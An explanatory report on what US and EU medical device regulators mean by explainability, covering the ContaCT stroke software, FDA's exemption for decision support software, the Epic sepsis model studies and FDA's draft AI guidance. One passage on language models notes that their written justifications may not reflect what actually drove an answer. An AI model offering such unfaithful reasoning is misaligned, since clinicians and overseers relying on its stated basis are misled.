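# What medical device regulators require when they ask for explainability

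## How medical algorithms are approved, and what "explainable" can mean

In medical device regulation, explainability is the demand that people be able to understand how software reaches its results, or at least what the results mean and how far to trust them. The demand grew with machine learning, in which a model learns its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Many of these models are opaque algorithms, meaning that nobody can follow how they get from input to output, even with full access to the model. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether doctors may use such software on patients. In the European Union, notified bodies, which are private organisations that governments authorise to assess devices for the EU market, make most of these decisions.

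ContaCT, Viz.ai's stroke-care software, is an early example. It looks for a large vessel occlusion, a clot in one of the brain's main arteries. FDA described how it works in a February 2018 decision summary, which the device consultancy Innolitics hosts as *DEN170073 · Viz.Al, Inc. · QAS · Feb 13, 2018 · Radiology*. The hospital's system sends the software a copy of each CT angiogram of the head, a scan taken after injecting dye to make the blood vessels visible. The software finds the large arteries, measures how far the dye extends along them and compares that length with a fixed threshold of 60 millimetres. If the length is below the threshold, a clot may be blocking the dye, and the software sends an alert to a stroke specialist's phone.

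### Why intended use comes first

Whether software counts as a medical device depends much more on its intended use than on how it works. Under US law, it is a device if the manufacturer intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress narrowed that definition in 2016. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists the exclusions: software for hospital administration, for healthy living unconnected with disease, for electronic patient records, and for storing or transferring certain data. Some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient, is also exempt. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. So a program that searches a brain scan for a clot is a device, but one that only transfers the scan between computers is not.

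The manufacturer's statement of intended use covers what the device is for, on whom and by whom. Viz.ai drew it narrowly. ContaCT notifies and does not diagnose. Radiologists go on reading every scan as before, and a specialist who gets an alert must look at the full-quality images before deciding anything. FDA's assessment of the risk leaned heavily on this. If the software raises a false alarm, FDA reasoned, a specialist loses a little time. If it misses a clot, no alert goes out, and the radiologist finds the clot when he or she would have found it anyway. Sell the same code as a tool for ruling out strokes and a missed clot could become an untreated patient, which would call for quite different evidence. (The reasoning assumes that radiologists read just as carefully and just as fast once they are used to the alerts. That is an assumption about people, and no description of the algorithm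 can settle it.)

### The routes to market

FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high). Manufacturers in every class must meet general controls, such as registering with FDA, keeping a quality system and reporting adverse events. The review a device goes through before sale depends largely on its class.

Most AI devices are class II and take the 510(k) route. The manufacturer names a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and shows that the new device has the same intended use. It must also show that the technology is the same, or that the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If FDA agrees that the two are "substantially equivalent", it clears the device, usually without a new clinical trial. In its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), FDA confirms that an AI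 device can meet this standard even if its predicate contains no AI.

A new kind of device has no predicate, so the law automatically puts it in class III, however low its risk. FDA's *De Novo Classification Process (Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation)* (2021) describes the De Novo route to a lower class. The manufacturer asks FDA to place the device in class I or II and shows that suitable controls will keep it safe and effective. If FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type, and the device can serve as a predicate for others. ContaCT came to market this way, and competitors followed. The 2025 entries in FDA's list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, include stroke software from Methinks, Brainomix and Siemens, all cleared through 510(k) under ContaCT's product code.

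Class III devices go through premarket approval (PMA). The manufacturer can't rely on a predicate and must supply clinical evidence, often from trials, that the device itself is safe and effective. FDA approved PAPNET, a system for rechecking cervical smears, in 1995, and it is generally considered the agency's first AI device, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

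FDA's list of AI-enabled devices held 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, which covered decisions up to 29 June. The true total is probably higher, since FDA finds entries mainly by searching public summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms, and warns that the list is not comprehensive. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) divides the total into 1,553 devices authorized by 510(k), 40 by De Novo and 21 by PMA. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the listed devices. About 96% of the list reached the market through 510(k), which compares a device with an earlier product, so whatever FDA asked of the first device of a type tends to shape what it asks of the rest.

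The European route also starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose. The manufacturer uses the rules in the EU's Medical Device Regulation to classify the device as class I, IIa, IIb or III, and assembles a technical file that includes an evaluation of the clinical evidence. For anything above class I, a notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines technical files, more closely for higher classes. If satisfied, it issues a certificate. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, which can then be sold throughout the EU. No EU agency fills the FDA's role in this process, and the manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body.

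### Which documents bind

Much of what people call an FDA requirement is a recommendation, and the difference matters a good deal for explainability.

Statutes and the regulations FDA issues under them are legally binding. So are special controls, which are requirements attached to one type of moderate-risk device. When FDA granted the ContaCT request, it created a type called radiological computer aided triage and notification software, and FDA (2020) published the order that formally placed the type in class II. Every later product of that type has to meet the same special controls. The manufacturer must describe the algorithm in detail, including its inputs, outputs, major components and limitations. It must also test on enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each, and show that the software speeds up review. The labelling, meaning the instructions and other information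 supplied with the device, must cover the intended patients and users, the compatible scanners, the test results and the situations in which the software may fail.

Guidance documents are not legally binding. FDA states in the 2025 draft that "should" means something is "suggested or recommended, but not required", and that a manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the law. Drafts carry even less weight because FDA issues them for comment, not for use. This one is on FDA's "B-list", the guidance it plans to publish as resources permit. In practice, guidance probably has more influence than its legal status suggests, because a manufacturer that departs from it must defend the alternative to the agency that wrote it.

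Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish technical standards on topics such as risk management and the software life cycle. These standards are voluntary unless a law adopts them. FDA recognises many of them, and a manufacturer can declare in its submission that it conforms to one. ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems, has been legally binding in the US since February 2026 because FDA's quality system regulation incorporates it.

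The Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act are binding law in every EU member state. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, is non-binding, and European standards are voluntary. However, if a manufacturer follows a "harmonised" standard, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

### What "explainable" asks for, and on whose behalf

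People use the word for at least four different demands, and a device can meet one while failing another completely.

In the strictest sense, an explainable model is one simple enough for a person to follow. Part of ContaCT comes close, because it compares a length with 60 millimetres. Anyone can understand that rule, and a doctor could check the measurement with an on-screen ruler. But the software first has to find the arteries, and Viz.ai developed the algorithm by training it on scans from several hospitals. If that step is opaque, the software as a whole is still hard to follow, even with a simple rule at the end.

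A more modest demand is for the reason behind a single output, such as why a scan set off an alert. Manufacturers often respond with an explanation feature, a part of the output meant to show why the device gave a particular result. FDA's definition of ContaCT's device type excludes the best-known kind, a heat map over the image, because software of this type may not mark the scan or direct the user to a particular spot in it. A product that pointed to the suspected clot would fall outside the definition and need a different classification. The specialist gets an alert and a preview of the scan and has to find the clot unaided.

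An accurate explanation can still mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank's model rejects her loan application, and the bank tells her that a balance of $14,000 would have changed the result. This is true of the model, but she will naturally assume that a larger balance would also work, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she has saved the money. Neither has to be true if the model is complex, and the explanation doesn't show what kind of model the bank uses. The paper deals with tables of personal data, not images, so its argument applies to brain scans only by analogy. Still, a doctor who sees a bright patch over an artery is likely to make similar assumptions.

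Regulators also ask manufacturers to describe how they built and tested the model. This description is a large part of transparency, which means telling people about a device's purpose, data, performance and limits. A manufacturer can fully meet this requirement with an opaque algorithm, because nobody has to understand the model's inner workings. The special controls for stroke software are mostly requirements of this kind.

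The last item is instructions for interpreting outputs. Viz.ai has to tell users that an alert is not a diagnosis, that the preview on the phone is compressed and unfit for diagnosis, and that the software may perform badly in certain circumstances, which it must specify. Günther and colleagues want to extend the idea to explanations themselves. Their "explanation cards" would state in plain language which conclusions an explanation supports and which it does not, making the provider rather than the reader responsible for knowing the difference.

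Whether an explanation is useful also depends on who is asking. A full technical description could satisfy a reviewer at FDA or a notified body but be useless to a clinician, a patient or an affected person. The reviewer sees the manufacturer's confidential file, and the public sees far less of it. FDA notes that its published summaries leave out most of what an application may contain, and in the summary for ContaCT it withheld even the workflow diagram. A clinician has the labelling and the alert, and perhaps a few minutes to act. A patient may want to know whether software was involved and how often it is wrong, but the special controls for stroke software do not require any information for patients. An affected person, in the legal sense, is anyone who is the subject of a decision made with the help of an algorithm, and that person may want grounds to contest it. The AI Act gives such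 people a right to an explanation in certain circumstances.

### How to read the test results

When nobody can follow how a model works, regulators have to judge it mostly by its test results. These include sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the device flags, and specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Innolitics gives a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6% for ContaCT, from a study of 300 past scans, half of them with a blocked vessel. The 95% confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty from testing a limited number of scans, are 81.2% to 92.5% for sensitivity and 83.7% to 93.9% for specificity.

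Round these figures to 88% and 90%, and suppose that a group of hospitals scans 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a blocked vessel:

| | Vessel blocked | Vessel not blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 88 | 90 | 178 |
| No alert | 12 | 810 | 822 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The specialist who receives an alert on the phone wants to know how likely the patient is to have a blocked vessel. This is the positive predictive value, and here it is 88 out of 178, or 49%. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who have no blocked vessel, is 810 out of 822, or 98.5%. Both values depend on how common blocked vessels are among the people scanned. In a group where half have one, as in the study, about 90% of the same software's alerts would be correct. A manufacturer can print sensitivity and specificity on a label, but each hospital has to work out the predictive values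 from its own patients.

Sensitivity and specificity also trade off against each other. If Viz.ai raised the threshold above 60 millimetres, more scans would fall below it and be flagged, so the software would catch more clots but raise more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all possible thresholds. It is the chance that the software rates a random scan with a clot as more suspicious than a random scan without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ContaCT scored 0.91. Innolitics' *StrokeSENS LVO* describes a later product of the same type, which had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 87.4%. Those numbers don't show which product is better, because the manufacturers tested on different scans and the confidence intervals overlap.

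None of this measures speed, which is the purpose of ContaCT. Innolitics reports a comparison on 44 scans in which the software sent its alert an average of 7.3 minutes after the scan, compared with 58.7 minutes for notification in ordinary care. All 44 scans showed a clot that the software had detected, so the average gain of about 51 minutes excludes patients whose clots it missed.

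## The US exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check

FDA can ask for test results only if the software is a device. For some clinical decision support software, that depends partly on whether a clinician can check the reasoning. Congress made this rule in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a correction on 29 January, gives the agency's current interpretation. A manufacturer whose software meets the exemption needs no clearance and does not have to ask FDA whether it qualifies.

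### The four criteria

Software is exempt only if the manufacturer intends it to meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a test on blood, tissue or another sample), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system, such as the leads of an electrocardiogram (ECG).
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
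3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

These are all statements about purpose. The statute does not require evidence that clinicians actually review the basis of a recommendation, or that they catch mistakes when they do.

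Software that analyses images cannot qualify for the exemption, however clearly it explains its output, because the first criterion concerns what goes into the software. Radiology software, which dominates FDA's AI list, could therefore never have used the exemption. FDA counts even taking a measurement from an image as analysis. ContaCT would be a device even if Viz.ai had written every step by hand, published the code and drawn the 60-millimetre line on the scan. But once a radiologist has read a scan and typed the finding into the patient's record, the finding is medical information, and exempt software may use it. Congress gave no reason in the text for this distinction. A plausible one is that a ward doctor can compare a recommendation with a lab value or a guideline but usually can't reread a CT scan.

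The distinction is less clear for measurements. FDA takes "pattern" to mean repeated measurements, so one glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Routine vital signs taken at separate clinical encounters generally don't count as a pattern, but hourly pulse and oxygen readings do, according to one of FDA's examples, even if the software takes them from the patient's record.

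The third criterion covers only advice to professionals. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, however good its explanations.

### What the clinician has to see

For the fourth condition, the independent-review criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the intended use, including which professionals should use the software and on which patients;
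- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the manufacturer developed and validated the algorithm, covering the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge whether it suits their own patients;
- with each output, the relevant facts about this patient and anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted input.

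Most of these items concern transparency, and only the last concerns a single result. FDA lists "AI/ML techniques" among the general approaches a manufacturer might name, so it does not rule out opaque algorithms.

In one of FDA's examples, a program reads a woman's medical record, including her latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options for her doctor. The manufacturer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The decision isn't urgent, and the labelling states the program's purpose, users and patients. FDA still calls it a device because the doctor can't tell which information the program takes from the record, whether the manufacturer kept its development and validation data separate, or which variables influenced the recommendation. The program would apparently stop being a device if the manufacturer disclosed those three things, even if its code and error rate stayed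 the same.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The earlier version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), was much stricter about what counts as a recommendation. Software failed the third criterion if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, produced a risk score for a particular disease, or supported a time-critical decision. FDA argued that clinicians are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, when software gives them a single answer instead of a list, and that urgency increases this bias.

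Lawyers for the industry objected that none of this was in the statute. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* points out that Congress asked only whether software supports or provides recommendations. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) notes that FDA had also dropped its 2019 draft's distinction between software that "drives" a decision and software that "informs" one. Senator Bill Cassidy made a similar complaint in April 2024, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the 2022 disclosure recommendations as "virtually impossible to meet", particularly for companies with proprietary methods to protect.

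The legal objection seems right about single answers, since a single recommendation still counts as a recommendation. It is weaker on urgency, because the statute requires independent review and a doctor with two minutes to act cannot independently review much.

The 2026 text roughly follows that division. FDA moved its discussion of automation bias and urgency to the independent-review criterion, which time-critical software fails because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check. FDA also removed the sentence saying that single answers make automation bias more likely. It now cites only one source on automation bias, a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decisions.

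Software that gives one specific answer still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", meaning that it will not enforce the device rules against the product. FDA's examples include several risk scores, although a risk score is not obviously an "option". FDA would not enforce the rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would enforce them if the software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, or also used genetic variants with no established relevance. FDA does not specify a cutoff between 24 hours and several years. Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA can withdraw this leniency more easily than if it had declared the products exempt.

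FDA also relaxed its disclosure expectations for manufacturers. It now expects a summary of the "general approach" instead of the logic or methods, in as much detail as suits the user, and says manufacturers should avoid overloading clinicians with information.

The 29 January reissue changed very little. A commentary in the National Law Review had pointed out that the 6 January text still included, possibly by oversight, a statement that time-critical software fails the third criterion. FDA deleted the statement and called this a minor correction. The deletion doesn't help manufacturers, because time-critical software fails the independent-review criterion anyway, and FDA still lists several examples of such software as failing both criteria.

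Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the 2026 updates "incremental" in its subtitle, while Medmarc describes a rewrite that significantly relaxes the rules. Each description fits different products. Urgent alarms are still devices, as before, but some long-range risk scores no longer need the review that the 2022 text required for all of them.

FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and the agency issued it without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device companies, welcomed much of the change but question whether FDA put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry that risk scores and likely diagnoses could harm patients if nobody has properly validated them. FDA still recommends that the labelling describe validation studies, which partly addresses this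 worry, but it won't review those studies before the product is sold.

### A sepsis warning built twice

Suppose a company makes a program that estimates a hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within 12 hours. It uses age, laboratory results and the vital signs that nurses record on their rounds. One version shows only "Sepsis risk: 72". Another also shows the readings behind the number, how much each one counted, which results are missing, and how the company trained and tested the model.

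| Criterion | Bare score | Explained score |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Probably passes, if the readings are occasional enough | Same |
| Uses medical information | Passes | Passes |
| Supports or provides recommendations | Fails, because it gives a specific diagnostic output | Fails for the same reason |
| Independent review | Fails, because there is nothing to review and too little time | Fails, because there is too little time |

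Both versions are devices. FDA gives a nearly identical example of a device: software that analyses patient information to detect sepsis and sets off an alarm. Enforcement discretion doesn't cover the explained version, because it applies only to software that meets the remaining criteria.

Another of FDA's examples is software that estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help doctors and patients plan. It can be sold without FDA review if it shows its inputs, method and evidence. Otherwise, it fails the independent-review criterion and needs authorization.

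### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, included a sepsis warning model in its product, and the model reached hundreds of US hospitals without FDA review. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, no such review was required before hospitals used the model, and no formal system monitored its safety across hospitals. The lack of review doesn't mean that the model met the four criteria for exemption, and under FDA's current interpretation a sepsis alarm plainly does not meet them all.

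Anyone with full access could have followed the first version too, because it was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Outsiders did not have full access because the model was proprietary.

Researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital used the model, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung research institute, the model missed 1,709 of these (67%) while sending alerts for 18% of patients. On those figures, roughly one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

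One of the researchers said Epic's own analysis was not wrong. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports results from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside validations.

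The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that, in a later study, the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests for sepsis. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, so its warnings may have reflected suspicions doctors already had. A list of inputs, which FDA recommends for exempt software, would have shown the antibiotics and might have led an alert clinician to question the model, but only testing could show how much of its accuracy depended on them.

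Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, using scores the software produced during real care. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed any suspicion of sepsis.

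It still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. The results may also overstate the software's performance, because Wong, Currey and colleagues followed Epic's advice and left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

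Epic's new version is a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees and is much harder to follow than a weighted sum. It is also more accurate than the old version. This doesn't prove that opaque models are better, because Epic fixed other problems at the same time and let each hospital tune the model to its own patients. But a rule that favoured the more explainable version would have favoured the less accurate one. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version as of August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

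### Explained software can escape testing

The exemption gives manufacturers a reason to explain their software, as Congress presumably intended. It also lets them substitute explanation for testing. In the mammography example, if a company keeps its inputs and key variables secret, its software is a device and the company must satisfy FDA that it works. A competitor selling identical code with fuller labelling faces no FDA review and no general or special controls.

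The exemption makes sense for simple software. If a program matches a patient's diagnosis to a published treatment guideline, the doctor can open the guideline and check the match. Requiring a clinical study would add cost and not much safety. The case for the exemption weakens as the statistics get more complicated. Suppose a model gives too little weight to kidney function and reports a risk of 12% when it should be 20%. A doctor who can see the patient's kidney results and a summary of the method cannot notice the error, because errors like this show up only across many patients. The labelling should describe validation studies, but a clinician between appointments then has to judge their quality instead of an FDA reviewer. The agency cites no experiment showing that clinicians catch such errors with the information it recommends, although it suggests that some developers may need usability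 testing.

Two safeguards limit the harm that exempt software can do. The exemption excludes software that analyzes images or supports urgent decisions, where mistakes can do the most immediate harm. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can also bring exempt decision support software back under FDA's control after finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary to publish the evidence, allow at least 30 days for comment and issue a final order. This process is slow, and someone first has to collect evidence of harm from products whose makers, unlike device makers, have no duty to report it.

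Companies can also have a financial reason to seek review. In May 2026 Bayesian Health announced a 510(k) clearance for its sepsis monitor, which it described as the first for continuous AI sepsis monitoring. In September the company reported in a press release that Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, had approved an add-on payment for the monitor (Bayesian Health, 2026). The payment programme covers hospital use of newly cleared technologies and helps offset the cost of installing them, according to epocrates.

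Software that doesn't explain its reasoning is supposed to be tested, but that requirement depends on FDA enforcing it. Epic's proprietary model was in hundreds of hospitals years before FDA cleared its competitor.

### Could a language model's explanation qualify?

The 2026 guidance doesn't mention language models, but its examples describe work they could do, such as suggesting possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a clinician to review and revise. A product built on a language model could do this in fluent prose, restate the patient's details, note which results are missing and cite a guideline for every suggestion. The manufacturer could add a plain-language description of the product's training and validation. Would these features and the description enable a clinician to review "the basis" for the recommendation?

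Whether a clinician can check the basis for a recommendation depends on what "basis" means. It could mean the evidence that supports the recommendation or whatever led the software to produce it. These are the same in a program that applies a guideline by fixed rules, but they can differ in a language model. The model may recommend a drug because of an irrelevant phrase in the notes, then write a sound justification with a genuine citation. Researchers have found that language models' written reasoning does not always reflect what determined their answers.

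FDA's text supports both readings. It emphasizes identifying sources that users can find and understand, which suggests that supporting evidence is enough. But FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, and it faulted the mammography program for not revealing the variables that influenced its output. A language model product could probably satisfy the evidence reading if its citations are real and the clinician opens them, but its text, however fluent, would not establish how it applied its logic to the patient.

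Gaps remain even if the exemption is read as requiring evidence that a clinician can check. Clinicians can use citations to check the diagnoses a model lists, but not to spot one it left out. FDA also treats software as a device if it generates a specific diagnosis using information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. The manufacturer of a model trained on a large part of the internet might argue that its product draws only on the guidelines it retrieves and cites, but it would struggle to prove that the training data had no influence on the answer.

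## What FDA reviewers and users are told about a model

If software doesn't qualify for the exemption, the manufacturer has to describe it to FDA. FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices sets out what that description should contain for 510(k), De Novo and PMA submissions.

FDA has been slow to finalise the draft. MedTech Dive (2026) reported that in April 2026 Michelle Tarver, director of the FDA center that reviews devices, told a conference that FDA planned to issue a final version and was still going through the comments. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that on 1 October FDA moved the document, still a draft, from its B-list for fiscal 2026 to its top priorities for fiscal 2027. Some of the draft's non-binding recommendations rest on rules that bind manufacturers. For instance, a device's labelling must give adequate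 directions for use, and a 510(k) summary must be detailed enough to show why FDA found the device equivalent to its predicate.

### Who gets which information

The manufacturer sends everything to FDA, puts some of it in the labelling for users, and puts less in a summary that FDA publishes. The manufacturer may leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the summary.

| Part of the submission | FDA, in confidence | Users | The public |
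|---|---|---|---|
| Device description | Inputs, outputs, place in the clinical workflow, degree of automation, all settings | What the AI does, its inputs, degree of automation | That the device uses AI, and what for |
| User interface | Screenshots, sample reports or a video | The interface itself | No specific recommendation |
| Labelling | Full text, for review | Full text | No specific recommendation |
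| Risk assessment | The risk management file | Known limitations | Limitations of the model |
| Data management | Sites, dates, cleaning, annotation, storage, separation of training and test data | Sources, sites, sample sizes, demographics | Sources, sizes, demographics, independence of the test data |
| Model description | Enough detail to rebuild the model | General methods and architecture | The class of model |
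| Model card | A copy, if there is one | Optional, in the labelling | Optional, in the summary |

The gap between what FDA reviewers and users are told is widest for details of the model itself. FDA wants the architecture, the input features and how the manufacturer chose them, the parameters, the training settings and how the manufacturer set any threshold. The description should be detailed enough "to enable a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". A manufacturer that started from a model someone else had trained should also identify the data used to train that model. It may not know this if it built on another company's foundation model, a large general model that others use to build products. One solution is for the other company to give FDA the information directly in a master file. The public may learn only that the device contains a "convolutional neural network".

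A complete description of how a neural network was built could let a reviewer rebuild it, but would not explain why it flags one scan and passes the next. FDA wants the description so it can find limitations and sources of bias, decide what performance tests the device needs, and see what the labelling should warn about.

When a model is opaque, FDA usually asks more about the data. Suppose every photograph of a melanoma in the training set includes a ruler. The model may learn to detect rulers, and reading its parameters probably won't reveal this. Test results won't reveal it either if the test photographs have the same flaw. FDA therefore asks where each dataset came from and how the manufacturer kept the test data away from the developers, and it generally wants test data from different sites. It also suggests that tests of AI devices may need a higher proportion of US patients than tests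 of other devices, partly because users can't see how the algorithms work.

Users should get a description of the development and test data, the results with confidence intervals, and the results for important patient groups. FDA also wants the labelling to include limitations too minor for a formal warning, such as a training set with few cases of a rare form of the disease. Patients count as users only if they operate the device, interpret its result or make decisions based on it. Stroke patients whose scans go through ContaCT usually do none of these, so the recommendations on patient labelling don't cover them.

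### How FDA uses the word "explainability"

The word "explainability" appears six times in FDA's draft, always in an appendix. Four of those uses are in Appendix B, on transparency, in a short passage headed "Explainability Information and Visualizations". FDA writes there that explainability tools "can be valuable in increasing model transparency and a user's confidence" in an output, but warns that poorly designed or untested ones "could also significantly mislead users".

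The passage ends with the advice that sponsors (the companies making the submission) "should develop and validate explainability metrics and visualizations" through appropriate testing. The sensible reading is that manufacturers should test a heat map if they include one, but don't have to justify leaving it out. Two sentences earlier, FDA says only that manufacturers "could" develop such tools as part of the interface, and its lists of recommended contents mention explanation features only as things to describe if the device has them.

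The other two uses are in Appendix D, on usability. FDA notes that models "vary in explainability and interpretability". A user can follow a simple decision tree, but FDA says a complete understanding of a deep neural network may not be possible "even with comprehensive information on its inputs, nodes, and weights". Users may therefore be unable to check for themselves whether a recommendation is appropriate. FDA adds that the challenges of "interpretability and explainability" grow when users have little training in reading model outputs, when they must act urgently, when the model has no evident biological mechanism, or when it changes through updates.

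FDA makes the same point in the main text, where it mentions "the opacity of many models" and their reliance on correlations that may have no plausible biological basis. It also lists as a risk that users may not easily understand the logic behind an output. Each time, its remedy is better information about the device. The closest FDA comes to requiring an explanation is an item in the labelling list, an account of "what the model output means and how it is intended to be used". This account covers how to interpret outputs in general, and FDA does not ask for the reasons behind any particular output.

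An earlier paper by FDA staff, *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* (Shick, Webber and colleagues, 2024), reported on a workshop with patients, health care providers, companies and others. Its definition of transparency covered a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, according to HealthExec's *Healthcare stakeholders to AI-equipped devices*. The definition in the 2025 draft covers performance and design information that people can "understand and act on", but doesn't mention logic. "Design" might be broad enough to include logic, so the change may not be significant.

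All this fits poorly with the exemption for decision support software, which relies on clinicians to check the basis for a recommendation. FDA accepts in the draft that clinicians may be unable to check this for some models, however much the manufacturer tells them.

### Testing whether users understand

FDA treats user misunderstanding as a safety risk that manufacturers should control like any other. The manufacturer starts by listing the tasks users perform, including "knowledge tasks" such as interpreting a result. It then identifies critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if a user does them wrongly or not at all. If there are any, the manufacturer should run human factors validation, in which people representing the intended users work with the finished interface while observers record their errors.

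If a device has no critical tasks, the manufacturer may not need to submit a validation report. It can still test usability to show that a risk control works, for example that an on-screen warning prevents a misreading. For such a test, it should write the protocol and analysis plan in advance, justify its method, and show that users can find and apply the information. For complex devices, FDA suggests a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they did next.

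The draft illustrates what this could involve with an invented product, the "Disease X screening model", which reads an ECG and reports whether the patient probably has a certain heart condition. Its instructions warn that a negative result should not rule out further tests in a high-risk patient. A quiz could check whether doctors remember the warning, but a better test would give them a high-risk patient with a negative result and see whether they still order a heart ultrasound. FDA's wording favours the second kind of test, since the agency asks for evidence that users can apply information "in the actual context of clinical decision-making". The draft does not include a pass mark, a minimum number of participants or sample questions.

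Passing such a test shows that doctors understand what the manufacturer told them, but not that they can recognise a wrong result. A doctor who knows that the software misses 16% of cases still can't tell whether a particular patient is one of them. FDA admits part of this problem when it says that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it.

FDA gives little evidence for the benefits of transparency. It states that appropriate information has more than doubled people's willingness to use a device, and that model cards can increase trust and understanding, but it cites no study for either claim. Willingness is also a poor measure of benefit, because a well-written label could make people more willing to use a bad device.

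### Model cards, and FDA's model summary

A model card is a short summary of a model in a standard format. FDA's example in Appendix E has fields for:

- the device, its version and its architecture;
- intended users, intended use, inputs, outputs and degree of automation;
- accuracy, known biases, failure modes and gaps in the data;
- risks, and arrangements for deployment and updates;
- the data used in development.

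FDA's example model card has no field for how the model reaches a result, beyond its architecture. FDA designed the example for non-technical readers and recommends expandable sections for digital cards. It doesn't require a card and says the example is not a template. The card still matters because it includes sensitivity and specificity, which FDA's separate list of contents for the public summary does not name, though that list does include the statistical confidence of predictions. FDA says manufacturers who skip the card should "still consider" including the information it would have contained.

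Appendix F contains a 510(k) summary for the Disease X model, with a completed card. The fictional manufacturer trained a convolutional neural network on 30,000 patients from two hospital networks and tested it on 25,000 patients in five health systems. The summary lists the patients' age, sex and race, and breaks down the results by age, race, hospital and make of ECG machine. The software has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83%, so if 200 of 1,000 patients have Disease X, it finds 168 of them and wrongly flags 136 of the others. According to the card, only 10% of the patients were under 40, so performance in that group is less certain.

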